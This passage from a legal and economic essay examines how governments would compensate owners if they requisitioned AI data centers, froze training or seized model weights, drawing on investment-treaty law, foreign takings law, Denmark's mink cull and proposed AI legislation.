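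If the Dutch government wanted to run its own programs in a data center, it would need the requisition law instead. A decree in Staatsblad (1966) sets compensation for requisitioned movable property at its value plus any further loss that is direct and unavoidable. An amendment in Staatsblad (1989) lists owners, tenants and hire-purchasers among those entitled to payment. A tenant of particular servers could therefore claim compensation, but a customer who only sends requests to a model is not on the list. Whoever benefits from the requisition must pay the compensation, so a private company that received the servers might have to pay for them.

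### What an investment treaty adds

In an investment treaty, two or more states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to pay, usually at market value, if they expropriate an investment. The investor can often bring its claim before international arbitrators instead of local judges. The arbitrators are not bound by a valuation rule in the country's own legislation, so a law like the one Parliament passed for Northern Rock would not determine how much compensation is owed.

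A state expropriates property directly when it takes the property or the title to it, and indirectly when the investor keeps the title but loses most of the value of owning it. Arbitrators usually ask whether there has been a "substantial deprivation". Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?*, which analyses the treaty between China and the Netherlands, explains that arbitrators have sometimes found one where a state replaced a company's managers.

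The article described an expropriation claim by Wingtech as doubtful because any blocked decision was still hypothetical. Wingtech has now been without control of Nexperia for more than a year, but it would have to persuade the arbitrators to count the court's measures together with the minister's order. International law treats courts as part of the state, but arbitrators are reluctant to call a court ruling an expropriation unless the proceedings were seriously unfair.

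Wingtech could win money without proving expropriation, because the treaty also promises fair and equitable treatment, which protects an investor's reasonable expectations about how the state will behave. Wingtech could argue that nobody expected a law about war and similar emergencies to apply to a dispute over a chief executive. The Dutch government could reply that the law was already in force when Wingtech invested. *A Crash Foretold?* describes the government's reading of the law as strained, but probably not bad enough to breach the treaty.

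The treaty also protects the free transfer of capital, which could make it harder for a government to keep AI chips or weights in the country. The treaty defines investments broadly enough that an investor might claim a right to move machines and intellectual property abroad as well as money. A veto that caused too little damage to count as expropriation could still breach this clause.

### Police powers and national security

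Under the police-powers doctrine, a state owes no compensation for genuine regulation that protects the public and does not discriminate, even if it costs investors a lot. A ban on training any model above a certain size would be a strong candidate for this exception. If the ban applied only to a Chinese-owned developer while a local rival continued similar work, the government would have to explain the difference in treatment.

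A state that defeats an expropriation claim may still be liable for unfair treatment. In 2000, the Czech central bank put a large failing bank under a government-appointed administrator, who quickly sold the business to a competitor. Saluka, a Dutch company that owned about 46 percent of the bank, brought a treaty claim. The arbitrators decided in 2006 that the central bank had used its regulatory powers legitimately, so there was no expropriation. But they found that the Czech Republic had treated Saluka unfairly, because it had helped other banks with the same kind of bad debts and refused to help this one.

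Unlike some treaties, the one between China and the Netherlands has no exception for national security, so the Dutch government would have to plead necessity. This is a defense in general international law for a state that faces a grave and imminent danger and has no other way to protect an essential interest. *A Crash Foretold?* notes that China was able to disrupt the supply of chips even though Nexperia's European factories had stayed where they were, so it is unclear that keeping them there was the only solution, as the defense requires.

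A security exception in an investment treaty can reduce the compensation a government owes without eliminating it. India canceled a satellite company's rights to radio spectrum in 2011, partly because the Indian armed forces wanted it. Investors from Mauritius brought a claim under a treaty with such an exception. In 2016, the arbitrators held that the exception covered the 60 percent of the spectrum reserved for military use but not the rest, and they later awarded the investors $111 million. If a government seized a data center and used 60 percent of the chips for defense and the rest for civilian research, an investor could similarly ask for compensation for the civilian share.

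Under the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, arbitrators hearing an investor's case must accept that the essential security exception applies if either government invokes it. If the United States invoked it after seizing a data center, a Korean shareholder would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment for compensation.

### A data center with foreign shareholders

Suppose a Dutch data center company is worth €5 billion. A Chinese fund and an American fund each own 20 percent, and Dutch investors own the rest. The minister orders the company not to move its chips without permission, then refuses a plan to send a third of them to Norway, where cheaper electricity would have saved €200 million.

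Under the 1952 Act, the company could ask for the €200 million it lost. The loss is 4 percent of the company's value, so the Chinese fund could hardly claim expropriation under the treaty. The fund might claim its €40 million share of the loss as a breach of the transfer clause, but the arbitrators would deduct anything it had already received through the company.

The funds' positions would differ much more if the government forced the company's owners to sell to an approved buyer for €3 billion. Each fund would receive €600 million for a stake that had been worth €1 billion. The Chinese fund could claim the missing €400 million in arbitration, but the American fund could not, because the United States and the Netherlands have no treaty that allows it. The American fund would have to sue under Dutch law or rely on the European Convention. LetterOne's failure to recover the shortfall from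 its forced sale in Britain is a discouraging precedent.

A German fund would have the same problem as the American one. In 2018, the European Union's highest court ruled that arbitration under a treaty between two member states was incompatible with EU law.

The Chinese fund might get more than its original €1 billion. Cypriot investors won $76.2 million in 2006 after Hungary took over the operation of two airport terminals in Budapest. The arbitrators found the expropriation unlawful and valued the investment as of the date of their award, because its value had risen since the seizure. If the data center company had grown to €10 billion by the time of an award, the same approach would value the fund's stake at €2 billion. After deducting the sale price, the government would owe €1.4 billion.

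Shareholders can also bring treaty claims more easily than American takings claims. After the AIG rescue, the Federal Circuit held that any right to sue belonged to AIG, not to its shareholder. Most investment treaties protect shares directly, so a minority shareholder can claim for a fall in their value even if the board decides not to sue.

A developer that wants treaty protection needs to arrange it early. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and then brought a claim under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. The arbitrators dismissed the case as an abuse of rights. If an American AI company waited for a minister's threat before transferring ownership of its Dutch data center to a holding company in a country with a better treaty, it could have its claim dismissed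 for the same reason.

What an investor can take to arbitration also depends on the treaty's wording. The 1986 treaty between Britain and China, which Jingye has invoked over British Steel, allows arbitration only about the amount of compensation for expropriation. Arbitrators have disagreed about whether such clauses also let them decide if an expropriation took place. The 2001 treaty in Wingtech's case covers a much wider range of disputes.

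### Five other countries

An owner without a useful treaty must rely on the law of the country where its property is. All five countries below normally pay for property they take, but they differ in how much they pay and in how they treat orders that only stop an activity.

| Country | Legal text | Must the state pay for taking property? | Measure | Does it cover a stop order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
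| Germany | Basic Law, Article 14 | Yes, and the statute that allows the taking must set the terms | Fair balance between public and private interests, usually near market value | Normally no, but a disproportionate burden can require payment |
| France | Declaration of 1789, Article 17 | Yes, in advance | "Just" compensation, normally the full direct, material and certain loss | Not under Article 17. Courts can award payment for a severe loss that falls on a few |
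| Canada | No constitutional clause. Common law and statutes, including the Emergencies Act, section 48 | Yes, unless a statute clearly rules it out | Depends on the statute. "Reasonable compensation" under the Emergencies Act | Yes under the Emergencies Act. Rarely otherwise |
| Australia | Constitution, section 51(xxxi) | Yes, when the federal government acquires property | "Just terms", usually market value | Only if the government or someone else gains property from it |
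| China | Constitution, Article 13. Civil Code, Article 117. Foreign Investment Law, Article 20 | Yes | "Fair and reasonable" compensation | No general right, but withdrawal of a valid license can require payment |

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the most useful foreign precedent for an order to stop training. In 2010, parliament extended the plants' working lives. After the Fukushima disaster the next year, it reversed the extension and set dates for closing them. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2016 that this was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing. But the court required compensation for some of the electricity the owners could no longer produce, and for investments they had made because of the extension.

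The Swedish company Vattenfall had also brought a treaty claim for about €4.7 billion. It dropped the arbitration in 2021, when the German government agreed to pay four energy companies €2.43 billion in total. Vattenfall received about €1.43 billion of that, or 30 percent of its claim. An AI developer could use the German ruling if the government had encouraged it to build a training cluster and then banned the training, but would have a much weaker case without such encouragement. In the United States, the company in *Allied-General* recovered nothing, even though the government had encouraged it to build its nuclear reprocessing plant.

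A French dairy case from 1938 is more favorable to owners who did nothing dangerous. Parliament had banned imitation cream to protect milk producers, which forced a company called La Fleurette to stop making its product. France's highest administrative court ordered the state to compensate the company, because the public should bear the cost of a measure taken for the public's benefit. But the product was harmless, and the law did not rule out payment. A French government that banned a model because it helped people make weapons could easily argue that the case was different.

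In France, a data center's owner may receive less if officials requisition it than if they expropriate it permanently. Under requisition rules from 1959, the owner could recover its costs, including a normal return on capital, but not the profit it would have made by using the property freely. During a chip shortage, this compensation could be far less than the market rent an American owner would claim.

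In Canada, a developer's right to compensation depends largely on which statute the government uses. If the government stopped a training run under the Emergencies Act, the developer could seek reasonable compensation for any resulting loss. Under the common law, the developer would have to show that the government had gained an advantage from the developer's property and left it with no reasonable use for that property. In 1978, a fish exporter won compensation for its lost goodwill after Parliament gave a state corporation a monopoly on its trade. A Canadian AI developer would have a similar claim if the government closed its business and gave its customers to a public laboratory.

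Australian courts also ask whether anyone gained from the government's action. Tobacco companies argued in 2012 that plain packaging had taken their trademarks, but the High Court ruled against them by six votes to one because nobody had acquired anything as a result. A developer seeking compensation for an order to stop training AI would probably lose for the same reason. It would have a stronger claim if the government copied its weights for government use, provided the court accepted that the weights were property.

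China's constitutional clause protects the private property of citizens, so a foreign AI company would rely mainly on the Foreign Investment Law. That law permits expropriation only in special circumstances and requires prompt, fair and reasonable compensation, but it gives no formula for calculating it. A Dutch company with a data center in China could try to bring a claim under the same treaty that Wingtech is using against the Netherlands.

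## Denmark's mink cull and whether compensation deters emergency action

In November 2020, the Danish government announced a cull of all farmed mink in the country, about 15 million animals, because it feared that a mutated coronavirus would weaken COVID-19 vaccines. Ministers made the decision in one evening, and officials are still settling compensation claims six years later. The cull is a useful test of whether the duty to pay would deter a government from acting in an AI emergency.

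### From a warning to an unlawful order

On October 1, 2020, the government decided to kill infected herds and any herd within 7.8 kilometers of one. A paper for that day's meeting, which Minkkommissionen (the official inquiry into the cull) later quoted, mentioned killing all the country's mink as a possible next step, at an estimated cost to the industry of 6–11 billion kroner (roughly €0.8–1.5 billion). The paper also warned that the law would have to change first, according to Folketinget's *Beretning om Minkkommissionens beretning* (2022), the Danish parliament's report on the inquiry. Ministers had asked officials to prepare for this possibility, but the inquiry found that nobody did.

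Statens Serum Institut (2020), Denmark's public health institute, issued its warning on November 3. By then the coronavirus had reached 191 mink farms. One variant, cluster 5, had been found on five farms and in 12 patient samples, and in early laboratory tests it resisted antibodies from people who had recovered from COVID-19. The institute concluded that continued mink farming during the epidemic posed a considerable risk to public health and might make vaccines less effective.

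But the environment ministry had asked the institute only what would happen if farmers carried on as normal into 2021. Farmers were about to kill roughly four-fifths of their mink for fur anyway, so the warning was mainly about the remaining breeding animals. Other experts were less alarmed. An assessment dated November 9, published by Folketinget (2020), found that the mutations were unlikely to have much effect on the first vaccines. Three days later, *Detection of new SARS-CoV-2 variants related to mink* (2020), from the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, said that only cluster 5 raised specific concern and needed more study.

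Ministers met online at 9:30 p.m. on November 3, six minutes after the last papers went out. Those papers discussed the legal basis for two ways of handling the mink. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen asked three or four times whether killing all the mink was necessary. The government had no power to kill healthy herds outside the zones, but nobody asked whether it did. Frederiksen announced the cull the next afternoon.

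The inquiry found that the environment minister, Mogens Jensen, learned of the problem on November 5 but did not correct the announcement. The public found out on November 8. Parliament passed the missing law on December 21, 47 days after the announcement, when nearly all the mink were already dead.

According to Folketinget, the inquiry found that the announcement was grossly misleading but that Frederiksen had not known about the legal problem. DW reported that the inquiry also criticized her office for actions that led to "clearly illegal instructions to authorities". Frederiksen said she regretted the mistakes but stood by the cull.

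### The bill

The government and four other parties reached a compensation deal on January 25, 2021, 82 days after the announcement. Under Finansministeriet's *Aftale om erstatning mv. til minkavlerne og følgeerhverv berørt af COVID-19* (2021), farmers would receive full compensation whether or not the cull legally counted as expropriation. The formula added up a farm's expected profits from 2022 to 2030, the value its sheds and cages would still have had in 2030, and the income lost on the animals killed in 2020. Its estimate of future fur prices was the average for 2010 to 2019, excluding the highest and lowest years.

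The deal also covered feed suppliers, fur processors and similar businesses if they earned more than half their revenue from Danish mink and could not easily switch to other work. In the United States, most of these businesses would have had no claim, and the farmers might have received less. Finansministeriet's *Samlet erstatning mv. til minkavlere og følgeerhverv* (2021) put the payment for future income and equipment at 8.9 billion kroner, and that for the dead animals at no more than 2.8 billion.

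| When officials made the estimate | Cost in billions of kroner | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2020 | 6–11 | Industry's losses if all mink were killed |
| Later in October 2020 | 0.6 | Animals and lost production on infected farms and in the zones |
| 2021 | 15.6–18.8 | Expected total after the compensation deal |
| Early 2024 | 29.5 | Compensation, demolition and administration |
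| Early 2026 | 29.1 | The same |

The latest figure, about €3.9 billion, is 55 to 87 percent above the 2021 forecast and a little over 1 percent of Denmark's 2020 GDP. The same share of American GDP would be more than $300 billion, far more than the rent for any data center discussed so far.

Payment has also been slow. B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026) reports that officials expect to close the last claims in the third quarter of 2028. They had hoped to finish in 2027, but the European Commission refused to extend its approval of the payments, which count as state aid, beyond April 1, 2027. Staff therefore had to stop calculating final awards until they had decided who qualified. By September 2026, contractors had demolished 332 of about 1,400 farms, according to B.T.'s *EU-nej til forlænget statsstøtte forsinker minkerstatninger* (2026).

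Denmark may face a second round of compensation claims, because in October 2026 the government decided to end mink farming by August 2029 (B.T., *Regeringen stopper al minkavl i Danmark*, 2026). A month later, the responsible minister could not say how much compensation more than 200 farmers might receive, or on what basis (Wolfenberg, *DD-beskyldning om tillidsbrud i regeringens kovending i minksagen*, 2026). Paying late can also increase what a state owes. In Norway, which decided in 2019 to close its fur farms, farmers are suing the state for 60 million kroner in interest on late compensation (Paulsen, *Rettssaken starter nå*, 2026).

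### What one case can show

The expected cost did not stop the Danish government once ministers believed the danger was serious. It may have influenced them a month earlier, when they chose the zones, which would cost about 500 million kroner, instead of a national cull. But Jensen told the inquiry that the cost of killing all the mink played no part in that meeting, and the health institute's director had said the zones were enough.

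Ignoring the law at first saved the government the almost seven weeks it would have spent waiting for parliament to pass a new one. But the government had known since October 1 that it needed one, and a bill drafted that month might have reduced the delay to days. The finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, described a process with two steps, in which the government first decided whether to spend the money and the responsible ministry then dealt with the law. In the mink case, officials completed the first step but forgot the second.

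The government also offered farmers a bonus for killing their animals quickly, though it had no legal authority for that either. Erhvervsministeriet's *Aftale om aflivning og midlertidigt forbud mod hold af mink* (2020), the agreement that led to the missing law, set the bonus at 30 kroner per mink for farmers who finished by November 19, plus 10 kroner in seven northern municipalities that met an earlier deadline. According to DKNyt's *Minkavlere får forhøjet bonus for at slå mink hurtigt ihjel*, a farmer with 10,000 mink could collect up to 400,000 kroner.

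The mink cull is easy to find because the government went ahead. If a minister dropped a plan after seeing the estimated bill, there would be no inquiry and probably no public record. The case therefore shows that a large bill does not always deter a government, but it doesn't show how often one does. The cull was also unusual within Denmark. Hansen writes in *Det danske minkerhverv* that the government had never before in effect closed a whole large industry.

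### Whether officials care about the bill

The usual economic argument for compensation is that a government able to take property for free would take too much. If officials have to pay for a data center, they should seize it only when it is worth more to the public than to its owner. On this view, the rule is meant to deter some seizures.

The law professor Daryl Levinson disputed the premise that having to pay compensation deters governments in *Making Government Pay* (2000). He argued that a company's managers care about costs because its owners want profits, but officials don't keep the money a government saves or pay for what it wastes. Officials respond to voters and interest groups, so spending matters to them only if it loses them political support. Compensation could make seizures easier, because it calms the owners, who would otherwise fight hardest, and spreads the expense over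 taxpayers who barely notice it.

The Danish case fits Levinson's theory quite well. Two opposition parties that had not joined the November agreement to kill the mink signed the January agreement to pay for them. Most of the political trouble came from the cull's lack of a legal basis. After the inquiry reported, a party that supported the government forced an early election, though Frederiksen's party still came first.

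Levinson's argument is weaker for legislators who have time to think, such as those who exempted existing machine guns from the 1986 ban partly to avoid paying for them. It may also be weaker for a city or a small agency with a fixed budget, because a single compensation award could force it to cut something voters care about.

Other scholars defend compensation for reasons that do not depend on how officials behave. In *Compensation for Takings* (1984), Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld treated it as insurance, because owners can rarely buy private insurance against a government seizure. That argument is strong for a farmer whose savings are all invested in a mink farm, or for the founders of a start-up with one model, but much weaker for a pension fund with shares in a thousand companies, which can absorb the loss of one data center.

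Brian Angelo Lee, in *Emergency Takings* (2015), criticized the rule that the government must pay for property it seizes in an emergency but not for property it destroys. One reason to pay in both cases is that owners who expect compensation have less reason to resist. Resistance matters more for AI than it did for mink, because fifteen million animals are harder to hide than model weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. He also calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A government that wanted every copy would therefore depend heavily on the developer's cooperation.

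### Paying for dangerous work

Compensation could also encourage developers to take risks, which economists call moral hazard. Blume, Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that landowners who expect full compensation may build too much on land the government is likely to need, because they lose nothing if the government takes the buildings.

Suppose a developer can spend $1.6 billion training either of two models. The cautious model would earn $7 billion. The more capable one would earn $10 billion, but has a 40 percent chance of proving so dangerous that the government destroys it.

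| If the government destroys the model, it pays | Average income from the capable model | The developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6 billion | The cautious model |
| The training cost | $6.64 billion | The cautious model |
| The full $10 billion | $10 billion | The capable model |

Full compensation changes the developer's decision, but repaying only the training cost does not. Congress can't pay that lower amount where the Constitution requires market value. But where the government would otherwise owe nothing, as with most stop orders, Congress could offer to repay the training cost without rewarding the developer for taking the risk.

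The objection is much weaker when the company being paid did not create the danger. If officials requisition a cloud company's chips to fight another company's runaway model, paying the cloud company does not reward recklessness. Refusing to pay may also lead a developer that discovers something alarming in its own model to keep quiet.

Denmark departed from its normal practice by paying infected farms in full for their lost production, but only if they held the necessary environmental permits. An AI law could similarly pay a developer that had followed the rules and reported the danger, and pay nothing to one that had hidden it.

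### Who pays in the United States

If the owner of a seized data center won a Tucker Act claim, the money would normally come from the Judgment Fund. Congress created the fund in 1956 as a permanent appropriation, with no overall limit, for judgments and settlements that no other part of the budget covers. The agency that seized the data center would not have to repay the fund.

That gives agencies an odd incentive to seize chips rather than rent them. An agency that rents chips from a cloud company pays from its own budget, and it must reimburse the Judgment Fund if it loses a dispute over the contract. If it seizes the same chips, the compensation comes from outside its budget. An agency couldn't openly plan on this, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. But if an official seized chips in a real emergency, the agency probably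 wouldn't have to cover the compensation itself.

The Energy Department's failure to collect nuclear waste suggests that such payments may have little effect on an agency. The department promised power companies that it would start taking their spent fuel in 1998, but it never has, and the Judgment Fund has paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages. The main obstacle is that Congress has not settled on a place to put the waste, and the damages have not been enough to make it do so.

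Congress can't easily escape a debt by refusing to fund it. It blocked most of the money for a program that had promised to cover some of health insurers' losses, but in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the insurers could still sue for about $12 billion.

The long wait for a judgment further weakens deterrence. The Pewee Coal Company waited eight years for its award, the length of two presidential terms. The official who orders a seizure will often have left office before a court decides how much compensation the government owes.

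### Deterrence, delay and cheaper measures

Compensation could affect an emergency response in different ways, and each calls for a different remedy. One is that officials might decide the total cost is too high. The Danish case and the Judgment Fund both suggest this is unlikely when a national government believes it faces a disaster, though the cost could matter when the danger is disputed.

Officials might also lose time working out which law applies, who may sign the order and whether anyone has money to promise. This delay seems a more serious problem for a careful government than the total compensation, because a few days can matter when a model is spreading or an attack is under way. Careless governments, like Denmark's, act before answering these questions and leave the owners with the uncertainty.

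Finally, officials might choose a measure like the June 2026 export order because it costs the government nothing. In the earlier example of a 90-day freeze, the developer lost $2.7 billion and would probably have received no compensation. Suppose officials could have dealt with the same danger by taking over one data center while the developer's other work continued, and that this would have cost taxpayers $1 billion. Choosing the freeze would save the government $1 billion but leave the country worse off, because the developer's loss is larger than that saving.

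This shift toward measures that require no compensation is probably the most likely effect of American law, since government lawyers can tell a seizure from a restriction on the first day. Denmark largely removed this incentive by promising full compensation whether or not the cull was an expropriation. A similar promise for AI would be expensive and would worsen the moral hazard, so Congress might limit the promise to costs, or to orders that lasted longer than a month.

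Uncertainty can also do damage before the government acts. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI company, argues that investors would pay less for a developer as soon as they took the threat of requisition seriously, making it harder for the company to pay for computing it had already ordered. The essay is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is plausible, and clear payment terms would reduce the financial part of investors' fear.

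### Ways to pay faster

The simplest remedy is to agree on a valuation formula before the emergency. Denmark had standard values for some farm animals, but Folketinget's *Hjemlen til aflivning af mink og rammen for erstatningshåndtering* (2020) noted in October 2020 that there were none for mink. For AI chips, a formula could use the average rent over the 90 days before the emergency, adjusted for the size of the cluster and how its chips are connected. A ten-year average like the Danish one would not work for chip models less than two years old.

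An American formula could not be final, because courts decide what compensation is just. It could still set the opening offer, and many owners might accept it to avoid years in court. But Denmark's formula has been slow to apply, partly because it required valuers to inspect every farm. A formula based on public prices and electricity records would need much less judgment.

Paying part of the compensation at the start would help owners even if the final amount stayed in dispute. The wartime requisition laws did this, and so does the Declaration of Taking Act of 1931, which still applies to land. Under that act, the government deposits its estimate with the court and becomes the owner immediately, and the former owner can usually withdraw the money while the case continues. If the estimate proves too high, the former owner may have to return some of the money, as happened with the California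 railway land.

In the example of 100,000 requisitioned chips, the government could immediately pay the owner $700 million, which is 75 percent of its own $933 million figure. If the owner later won its full claim of $1.83 billion, this early payment would cut three years' interest from $329 million to $203 million. But the Judgment Fund pays only judgments and settlements, so Congress would have to appropriate separate money for the first payment.

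Arbitration, which the pesticide law in *Monsanto* used, could shorten the wait for the rest, but only if there are enough qualified people to decide the claims. Denmark had to create a special commission because its existing commissions could not handle so many farms. A seizure of AI chips would produce far fewer claims, though each would be harder to value.

A standby contract could make a seizure unnecessary. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, US airlines promise to supply aircraft to the military in an emergency and get access to its peacetime business in return. The military called on them during the Gulf War in 1990, before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and during the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021.

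The government could similarly pay cloud companies for the right to use their chips at a day's notice and an agreed price. At the estimated reserved rate of $4.30 an hour, 100,000 B200 chips rent for about $3.8 billion a year. An annual fee of 2 percent of that would be about $75 million, or $750 million over a decade. The ten-year total is almost as much as the difference between the two sides' rent figures in the requisition example, so the contract might not save money, but it would give the government the chips sooner. The cloud company could also warn its customers in advance and give a discount to those willing to be interrupted.

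Standby contracts are less useful against a developer that doesn't want to stop. For such developers, Congress could put the terms in a license to train very large models. The license might let the government halt training for 30 days without paying, but require it to cover the cost of idle chips after that and to pay a set price if it takes the weights. Developers and their lenders could plan around those terms. But the raisin case suggests that a court might refuse to enforce them if it thought the company already had a right to train such models.

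### What AI bills and treaty proposals offer

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. The department would also propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including possible nationalization, but the bill does not set terms for paying the owners. Sanders's bill, which is framed as a tax, would not pay companies for their stock.

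The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would protect the developer from a weak or hasty order, but would not by itself entitle the developer to compensation. A block would restrict the model without seizing it, so unless Congress added a payment clause, the developer would have to seek compensation under the *Penn Central* test and would probably lose.

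Proposals for an international halt raise bigger questions about compensation. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a plan in which countries would ban training above a set amount of computing and move all large groups of chips into monitored data centers. If monitoring failed, the countries might have to switch the chips off. Barnett discusses the political obstacles, including lobbying by AI companies, but not compensation for the chips' owners.

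In the United States, the government would probably not have to compensate owners for the training ban. Making owners hand their chips over to a site run by someone else would look much more like a physical taking, even if they kept the title. A treaty would not remove their claims, because the Supreme Court has held that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. China's government would have more freedom to set its own compensation terms, so the same agreement could cost the two countries very different amounts.

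The plan would let companies keep running existing models, which would reduce their losses and any compensation. The cost of a halt would still grow with every new data center, so a government that expected to need one would have a financial reason to agree on terms early.

After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many semiautomatic rifles and shotguns, bought about 650,000 guns from their owners, and paid for the buyback by temporarily raising a health tax. A similar levy on computing could pay for chips that a treaty took out of use, and the companies that had built the most would contribute the most.
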